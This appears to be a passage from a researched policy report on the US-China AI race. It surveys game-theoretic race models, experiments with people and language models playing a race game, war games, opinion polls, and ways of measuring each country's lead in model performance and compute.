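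The danger cancels out only if the rival will race regardless and one's own restraint doesn't lower the risk. In the left-hand column, where China restrains itself, American restraint removes the danger, so the danger counts in full against racing. The bleak result depends on the first premise of the race argument, that the rival will continue whatever we do.

### Racing to the Precipice

A country that races can still choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

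A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by d. How careful can the leader afford to be?

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by setting its own safety below s − d.
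2. Overtaking is therefore worth slightly less than s − d to the second team.
3. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of a rival's success.
4. So the second team overtakes only if s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

To keep its lead, the leader can choose a safety level of at most d/e, or 1 if d is larger than e, which matches the paper's formula. With d = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team then gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind, and slightly less than 0.2 by cutting its safety enough to win. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the second team would get 0.25 by staying behind and almost 0.3 by overtaking, so the leader would lose the race. The threat of being overtaken therefore makes the leader accept a 60% chance of a disaster that neither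 team wants.

A lead of 0.2 is the advantage a team would get by giving up a fifth of all possible precautions. Nobody has worked out how many months or how much computing power that equals.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and his co-authors compared three conditions: teams know nobody's capability, each knows only its own, or all know everyone's. They drew capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in skill tend to outweigh anything a team can gain by cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

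| Enmity e | μ | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows how strong any team is, including itself. A team in that position might already be ahead, in which case cutting corners on safety would only add danger. When teams know only their own strength, the weak ones cut corners because they have little chance of winning otherwise. When everyone's strength is public, the danger comes from close races, in which a small cut in safety decides the winner.

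This also explains why openness becomes the worst condition when μ is large. If teams know only their own strength, the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ². Under openness, the danger comes from the teams being close in strength, which becomes less likely only as 1/μ. At an enmity of 0.5, openness becomes more dangerous than private knowledge when μ passes about 1.67.

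The paper's abstract says that the danger increases the more teams know, but the first row of the table is a counterexample. The advice to stay ignorant is also hard to follow. Armstrong and colleagues argued that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capability because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That was more plausible in 2013 than it is today, when developers test their models constantly.

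The model also assumes that the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) instead makes the chance of winning depend on the gap in scores and on a number m, called decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and more than 99% if m is 30.

They found that revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. States may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and cut safety to win. When luck matters a lot, the calming effect is stronger, and openness is safer than private knowledge. When small leads decide the race and enmity is high, openness can be more dangerous. In their main example (μ = 1.44, enmity 0.9), openness becomes the more dangerous condition at m = 6. But in the limit where the higher score always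 wins, Armstrong's formulas give almost the same risk for the same μ and enmity, about 49.5%, whether capabilities are public or private.

Emery-Xu and colleagues say that decisiveness is probably high when a new technology is an iteration of an old one. Frontier models that scale up known methods fit that description better than early research on nuclear fission did. Their example of openness speeding up a close race is Sputnik, after which the United States hurried its delayed satellite programme. They chose their historical cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

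In both models, only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. In a 2023 preprint, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness cause one too, as it could if both countries run dangerous systems. Each state then bears all the disadvantages of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so both become less careful. If neither state knows its own capability, the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's, and enmity is 0.5, then safety falls by a quarter unless it was already at the maximum.

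In Armstrong's model, a bigger lead always makes the leader safer, which is what people hope for when they want a lead to buy time for alignment. But the preprint *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that a larger gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high. In its model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable won't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

### Rivals that can respond

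Armstrong's teams choose once, but governments watch each other for years and can change speed as they go. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pausing doesn't remove this risk at once, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety knowledge catches up.

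Profits grow faster when both firms race than when both pace, and the firms weigh this extra growth against the risk of disaster. Suppose joint racing raises each firm's profits by 10% a year and safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed of development. Joint pacing then lowers profit growth by 5 percentage points a year, and is worth more to both firms if racing carries a disaster risk equivalent to more than about 5% a year.

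Whether the firms pace themselves depends partly on the level of risk. They race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing by both is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. At intermediate levels, either can happen, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt. Faster safety research favours pacing, but a race is still possible even when safety research nearly keeps up with development.

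Secrecy makes restraint harder in these models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hide their newest systems until deployment. A longer delay before deployment makes cheating more attractive, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that in a related kind of race, firms eventually stop in every equilibrium if transparency is above a threshold, but racing forever can be an equilibrium if transparency is below it.

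This is compatible with Armstrong's warning about information because information has different effects in single and continuing contests. In a single contest, learning that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut corners, and the team has no later chance to reward restraint. In a continuing contest, a state that sees its rival speed up can do the same, and this threat helps keep both slow. Openness is likely to help most when the two sides already have an arrangement to protect. Without one, publishing capabilities may just show them how close they are and encourage them to cut corners.

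### Safety warnings that speed up a rival

Those models take the amount of secrecy as given. In a November 2026 paper, Haotian Ding, of Renmin University of China, treats secrecy as a choice. He groups *The Simple Game Theory of AI Race*, by Biais, Landier and Vives (2026), with the work on how gaps in what rivals can observe affect risk-taking and restraint.

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a lab that has found a dangerous capability in its own system. A public warning lets defenders prepare, for instance by patching software. But more advanced projects produce such findings more often, so a warning is also evidence that the lab is ahead, and a rival may respond by speeding up. Labs with the most valuable leads lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. The rival knows this and therefore treats a warning as weaker evidence of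 a lead than a randomly chosen finding would be.

His numerical example shows how rewarding labs for warnings can make accidents more likely. At a moderate reward, 18% of advanced labs with a dangerous finding report it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, but the warnings still slightly lower the chance of an accident. At a higher reward, the shares of labs reporting rise to 33% and 50%, but the rival speeds up after every warning and accidents become more likely. Adding a confidential channel to defenders at the moderate reward cuts the rival's response from 61% of public warnings to 8% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

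The size of these effects depends on numbers chosen for illustration. The more general result is that if a lab's only reason to warn is to avoid an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings reduce the risk even when they provoke a rival, because the lab would keep quiet if warning didn't reduce the risk.

There is little real-world evidence of how labs react to a rival's safety warning. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April 2026, and OpenAI soon widened its own programme giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools, but Haotian Ding notes that public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. His clearer example is of a lab reacting to a rumour of progress rather than a safety warning. OpenAI reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing about a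 breakthrough elsewhere.

### Whether the race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman derive their three dangers of racing (war, loss of control and concentrated power at home) from the race argument's own assumptions. These assumptions are that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

The argument about war is the most developed. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to race without giving a rival reason to attack data centres or chip factories first. The rival might not understand the stakes, but the race argument assumes it does. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely at the scale required. Or the rival might believe it could still win, which requires a close race.

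In Armstrong's model, a close race is especially dangerous because the leader is most likely to lose its lead by taking precautions. A state with a wide lead can take more precautions but gives its rival more reason to attack. Advocates of racing would therefore need a lead wide enough for safety but narrow enough that the rival still hopes to catch up, and such a lead may not exist.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", their name for the stag hunt, because a state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected others to. Their argument shows that winning is worth less than advocates think, but not how much less. In the example above, the payoff from racing alone must fall from 100 to below 70 before the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If the dangers together are modest, the prisoner's dilemma remains. Katzke and Futerman deliberately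 take no position on how likely loss of control is, and a leader who welcomed more power at home wouldn't count the third danger as a harm. The argument is also less useful to a state that is sure its rival is already racing.

### Kreps's case for speed

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues the opposite, that accelerating AGI development could enhance strategic stability. This claim appears in the subtitle of her chapter "Racing Toward Clarity", published in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). The publisher's summary of the collection, to which Brundage and colleagues also contributed, describes a dispute over whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. If the ambiguous period is more dangerous, there is a case for getting through it quickly. Rendall and colleagues cite her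 chapter among works suggesting that AGI could reduce wars caused by misperception and miscalculation.

The strength of this case depends partly on how much racing raises the yearly risk of war. Suppose that without racing, the ambiguous period would last four years with a 5% risk of war each year, or about 19% in total. Racing might shorten the period to two years. If it also raised the yearly risk to 8%, the total would fall to about 15%, but if it raised the yearly risk to 12%, the total would be about 23%. Katzke and Futerman's argument about war suggests a large rise in the yearly risk.

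Clarity also has to reassure both governments. If they learned that AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, they could stop planning for the worst, but learning that one of them was months from being able to disarm the other would trigger war. Kreps's argument therefore works best if AGI doesn't give a decisive advantage, and Katzke and Futerman's works best if it does. The arrival of AGI might not settle the question because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and the two sides may assess the same systems differently.

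### Assumptions nobody has measured

In Armstrong's model, changing only the level of enmity can greatly change the chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.2, the chance is zero if enmity is 0.2, 60% if it is 0.5 and 80% if it is 1. Nobody knows the level of enmity for the United States or China. It would measure how much worse each government considers safe AI in the other's hands than in its own, and it probably varies between leaders and over time.

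How much precautions slow development is easier to study. Developers could record how long each test or safeguard delays a release. If the delay is usually a few days, teams gain little by cutting corners, and μ is in effect large. This would support Abiri's view that following ordinary rules doesn't mean losing the lead. It would also put the race in the range where, by Armstrong's formulas, openness is riskier than private knowledge.

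Whether openness about capabilities calms a race depends on decisiveness, which Emery-Xu and colleagues admit is hard to quantify. They suggest looking at how confident officials and scientists sound about the pace of research. That would show what states believe about decisiveness, which is enough to predict how careful they will be but not who will win.

The chance of catastrophe determines whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and whether Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts racing or pacing. There is no record of past superintelligence projects from which to estimate that chance. It is also unknown how much the danger grows when a second country joins the race, and the cancellation effect assumes that it doesn't grow at all. The length of the race matters too. *To regulate or not* (2019) finds that in a long race, some conditions call for encouraging risk-taking rather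 than compliance with safety rules.

Nearly all these models also assume that players calculate correctly. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people playing a race game seemed to respond more to their position and their opponent's last move than to the size of the risk.

In Armstrong's model, lower enmity between teams never makes a disaster more likely, whatever the teams know about each other. The claim that a wider American lead would make the race safer is less secure. It holds in the model partly because the trailing team can't bomb a data centre, steal the leader's work or cause a disaster of its own.

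## What experiments and simulations show

The most direct evidence on how people behave in such a race comes from an online experiment that Fernández Domingos and Han published in July 2026.

### People in a two-player race

The researchers paired strangers and told each one to play a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points that round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and ended with probability 0.2 after the fifth and each later round, which gives an average of nine rounds. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

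Only winners and tied players risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The value of caution depended heavily on the maximum risk. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61 points each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

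Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through the research platform Prolific. Their main analysis covers 338 of them, in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round on. The average age was 28.5, and 44% came from South Africa.

People chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference (0.03 standard deviations, p = 0.84). A person's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, also didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe.

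The 10% group took more risks than the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, but this comparison is shaky. The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing the earlier results and ran it months later on a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. In the models that control for nationality, the treatments do not differ significantly.

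In exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not planned in advance, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high in the main models, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65% to 70%. The preregistered model, which allows each pair its own general level of risk-taking, gives a smaller estimate of 1.3 times (p = 0.057). Part of the pattern may therefore exist because some pairs were more reckless than others.

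The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people take risks. In the most favorable model, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (p = 0.048), enough to move a 50% chance to 57%. A one-step gap opens after one player chooses Unsafe and the other chooses Safe for two rounds. The p-value rises to 0.113 if the model leaves out first-round choices, and it is 0.064 in the preregistered model. These estimates apply only after a round in which both players chose Safe. After a player's own unsafe choice, the main models imply that being behind was associated with slightly fewer unsafe choices.

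Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition itself makes people reckless. Testing that would take a version in which some participants develop the technology without a rival.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues put seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through this race for *Humans Are More Diverse*, with each model playing against a copy of itself. Fernández Domingos and Han co-authored both studies, which share a design.

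The table shows how often people and the five models with published figures chose Unsafe in each treatment, to the nearest percentage point. The first row is the prediction of an evolutionary model, in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population.

| Maximum risk | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
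| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

GPT-5-nano was cautious at every level of risk, while the Gemini models were reckless when risk was low and less so when it was high. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human averages, but its choices depended on different cues. The opponent's last move had 48% of the weight in a statistical model predicting people's choices, but only 7% in a model predicting GPT-5.4-nano's.

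People also varied far more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. Human players used all eleven, Claude Opus 5 used two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. Some of this narrowness probably comes from the design, because a cautious model that plays only against itself never has to respond to an aggressive opponent.

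A government might use such a model to play Beijing in a simulation, or to advise on whether to speed up AI development, and its choice of model could then determine the answer. Running the simulation a thousand times would not expose the problem, because one model's answers cluster together and officials could mistake that agreement for certainty.

The wording of the instructions matters even more. Pham and colleagues added a sentence describing the company's executive on a six-level scale of risk tolerance. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk appetite had almost no correlation with unsafe play (−0.015). So if an analyst tells a model to play a risk-loving Chinese leadership, the model will make risky moves because of that instruction, and those moves are not evidence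 of how the real leadership would act.

It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues checked only one in detail, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Its share of unsafe choices ranged from 0% to about 33%, depending on the story used to present the same game. Stronger models presumably track the race better, but they would need a similar check before anyone relied on their advice in a race.

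Tests closer to statecraft also have gaps. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests language models on nuclear crises with and without added sentences saying that the state's survival is at stake and raising a nuclear strike as an option. Its arms-control scenarios always include an added sentence, so it can't measure how framing affects a model's willingness to accept limits.

### War games between states

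In war games, people act as officials in an invented crisis. The games include things the laboratory race leaves out, such as allies, threats and arguments within a government. The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance how the rival behaves.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) is the most systematic example involving the United States and China. In it, 214 people with academic, military, intelligence or government backgrounds formed 48 teams and played through a fictional naval crisis set in 2026. The organisers randomly varied how accurate an AI-enabled weapon was and how well its crew had trained. They then told every team that the weapon had not worked as intended, and randomly assigned each team a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo. Language models played the same game and behaved differently from the experts. The game can show how Americans respond to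 a hostile or a cautious China, but not which one they face. It also concerns using a weapon in a crisis rather than racing to build AI.

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, simulates a race between states and AI companies. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players chose the ban, but the people running the game supplied the link between the ban and an invasion. That link may be a sensible guess, and a session like this can make players think about it, but the session isn't evidence that a ban would make an invasion more likely.

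RAND has run a much larger series, called Day After AGI. Participants play the senior committee of the US National Security Council and have two hours to recommend a response to an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) discusses one of the scenarios, "Two Moonshots". RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, an average of about 13 people per run and fewer than six runs per scenario. He describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction, which is right because the players represent only Washington and the scenario writers decide how the rest of the world acts.

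Researchers could test the race argument with a war game by running one scenario many times and changing only what each side knows about the other's progress. There is no known study of this kind on an AI race between states.

### Whether mentioning China changes opinion

Politicians and companies that cite China as a reason not to regulate AI presumably expect the argument to persuade people. The best experiment on this dates back to June 2018. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a larger report by the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), describes the preregistered test of 2,000 American adults. Some read a short article arguing that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Others read that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, and one version of that article also appealed to common humanity. A comparison group read no article.

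The message about staying ahead barely changed what people wanted, while the plain warning about war cut agreement with more military AI spending by 27%. Many people saw no need to choose between more military AI spending and cooperation with China. Answers on the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), although only 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military spending.

Two features limit the result. All participants, including the comparison group, first read that analysts believed a US-China AI arms race was beginning. The experiment could therefore measure only the effect of a further message, not the effect of mentioning the race at all, which may be what matters. Participants also answered questions about military spending and cooperation, not about domestic regulation or a pause.

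Experiments on public support for autonomous weapons give mixed results. *AI on the Battlefield?* surveyed 2,500 Americans and found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when respondents learned that rivals were already developing them. Support also rose when the developers were allies, so fear of an enemy can't be the whole explanation. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a Peace Research Center Prague experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, found no significant difference in support when the opponent was a terrorist group rather than an aggressive state.

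The evidence on regulation comes mostly from ordinary polls. America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling group, asked the same people whether they wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, before and after they considered China becoming the world leader. Support rose by 14 points, but only to 33%, and some of that rise may come from respondents guessing what the pollster wanted to hear. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 voters, in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if those rules might let China take the lead.

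Americans do care about leading in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37% of 2,000 respondents gave it the highest possible importance. Many also think the United States has already lost its lead. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June, about three times as many said China was ahead in AI as said the United States was. A warning that China might get ahead will not be news to people who think it already is, which could be one reason such warnings move opinion so little.

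There appears to be no randomised experiment that tests whether mentioning China changes support for AI regulation or for a pause. Such an experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could describe the same one-year pause to everyone, tell a random third that China is close behind and another third that China would pause too, and compare support. Including legislators and their staff would make the results more useful, because they are the main audience for the race argument.

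### From the laboratory to governments

The laboratory result most likely to hold outside the laboratory is the tendency to match an opponent's last move. It was the strongest pattern in the race experiment with human players, and Fernández Domingos and Han note that it agrees with a large body of work on repeated prisoner's dilemmas. It also resembles the security dilemma between states.

But the participants always knew what they were responding to, because after each round the screen showed both players' choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. A government can see some of a rival's spending and its released models, but much less of how carefully the rival tests them. It might therefore act recklessly because it wrongly believes the rival has done so, or fail to reward the rival's restraint because it didn't notice it.

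The effect of falling behind, if it is real, is also hard to apply to governments. Players in the experiment knew the score, but a government has to estimate how far ahead or behind it is. A government that wrongly believed it was behind could take the risks of a trailing player while in the lead. The experiment provides no data on how such mistakes affect risk-taking.

The experimenters also fixed the payoffs, so each player knew the value of winning and the most that could go wrong, while governments disagree about both. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas a serious AI accident could also hurt the loser and countries that never took part. People might be more careful if their choices could wipe out someone else's earnings too, or less careful if caution could no longer protect them from the other player's choices. The experiment also differed from the rivalry between Washington and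 Beijing because players competed for £2 in a single session with a stranger, without talks or inspections.

A follow-up could close part of this gap by showing some pairs an accurate score, others a score with random errors, and others no score. This would test whether uncertainty about a rival makes people more careful, as some formal models predict, or leads them to assume the worst.

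## Measuring how far ahead a country is

Washington and Beijing can estimate who is ahead by comparing how well each country's best models perform, how much computing power each country has, or how widely each uses AI. In late 2026, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones in performance by roughly three to seven months, and the United States has about nine times as much computing power. Specialists disagree about which country is ahead in adoption.

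A country can lead in compute, models or adoption without leading in all three. Compute goes into AI research, models come out of it, and adoption turns models into economic or military power. A country short of compute can still build good models by working efficiently or by copying, and a country with slightly worse models can gain more from AI by using it more.

### Performance in months

The lag in months is the time since an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does today. Testers replace each benchmark, a standard set of tasks, once models master it. This makes models from different years difficult to compare, because scores from 2024 and 2026 often come from different tests.

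*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to compare AI models that never took the same test. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The model's expected score is σ(a(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and it approaches 100% as capability rises far above difficulty and zero as it falls far below. Researchers can estimate all these values together because many models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks.

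By this index, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Some open-weight models are American, but most of the leading ones are Chinese, so the figure is a fair approximation of the gap between the two countries.

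*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index, from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. But the lag depends on the date chosen. When Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, it was 64 days. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and on that date the lag was 52 days.

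China's lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops. Suppose China's best lab releases a model every six months and each one arrives two months behind. The lag then climbs from two months to eight before the next release, and averages five. People who measure on release day conclude that China has nearly caught up, while people who measure just before the next release see a comfortable American lead. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, described this cycle after the Chinese model GLM 5 came out, writing that a new model sets off talk of convergence every four to six months while the gap stays at about six months.

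Estimates of China's lag varied within a few months in 2026. In April the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In May Dario Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. By Raschka's method, though, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. CAISI's figure was only for DeepSeek's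 model, which Moonshot overtook three months later.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. A percentage gap shrinks as both sides approach the top of a test, so it can be small just when the leader has moved on to something harder. In December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on a composite calculated by SemiAnalysis, a gap of less than 2%. By then OpenAI had moved on to o1, which DeepSeek had not yet matched.

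### Why public scores can mislead

Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, for instance by training on similar questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Closed developers can tune their models too, so tuning accounts for the difference only to the extent that open developers do more of it. The private tests may also cover skills in which open models are weaker. Either way, a lag measured on public tests is probably too short.

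A developer's own figures need more caution, because the developer chooses which tests to publish. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for its model Kimi K3. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked lower on actual work than on tests. At launch it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. But 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that it came 13th on Agent Arena, which rates models from real sessions using signs such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands. In this case there were more than 17,500 sessions. One American company can hold several places in such a ranking, so 13th may be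 closer to the front than it sounds, but the result still suggests that the model is better at tests than at users' own tasks.

The average lag also hides differences between skills. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 on writing working attacks for known software flaws, and it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. If the fear is that China will use AI against American infrastructure, the cyber lag matters more than the four-month average. Kimi K3 still poses a risk, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks and anyone can download it.

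Public scores also leave out models that companies have built but not released. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published charts of the company's progress since its first Claude model, including three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so public scores understate an American lead only if American labs wait longer before release. If an American lab uses a model internally for four months before release and a Chinese lab for one, a three-month lag between their public models means the Chinese lab is six months behind.

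One chart in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) shows pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published his company's loss curve in November. Pretraining loss is useful to outsiders because tuning a finished model to benchmarks does not change it. But it doesn't measure gains from later training. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro largely by giving Kimi K3 more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. The improvement cut the lag at release from 95 days to 64, but would barely show up in pretraining loss. Labs also seldom publish their loss curves, so outsiders can't yet compare the two countries this way.

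Chinese developers know about their own unreleased work, which makes their private expectations informative. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at below 20%. His estimate didn't help promote Qwen, which is a reason to believe him, although pessimism can also help a researcher ask for more chips. He gave it six months before Kimi K3 came out. It also doesn't measure the size of the gap, since a Chinese company could stay two months behind for years without taking the lead.

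### Compute as a ratio

To estimate a country's compute, researchers collect figures on chip production, sales and data centres, then multiply the number of each type of chip by its speed. They usually state the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of the world's capacity and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the ratio at ten to one later that year. The latest estimate, from October 2026, is about nine to one and comes from Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought. The estimates use different methods, so they don't show a trend.

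The totals change quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 Google-designed TPU chips, 65% more than in the second. Because the newer chips are faster, the total computing power shipped grew even more, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Counting only chips would have missed a good part of that increase.

Comparisons between companies depend on the choice of companies. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), however, reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Those two companies are small, and a comparison with Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, would presumably give a much lower ratio.

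Smuggled and rented chips make the American advantage look bigger than it is. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China will rely partly on smuggling, and its estimate of Chinese compute also includes Huawei chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are legal but also easy to miss, because they are in another country and often belong to someone else. The New York Times reported, for example, that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia. If hidden chips increased China's known compute by half, and a nine-to-one estimate had counted them as American, the real ratio would be 8.5 to 1.5, or less than six to one.

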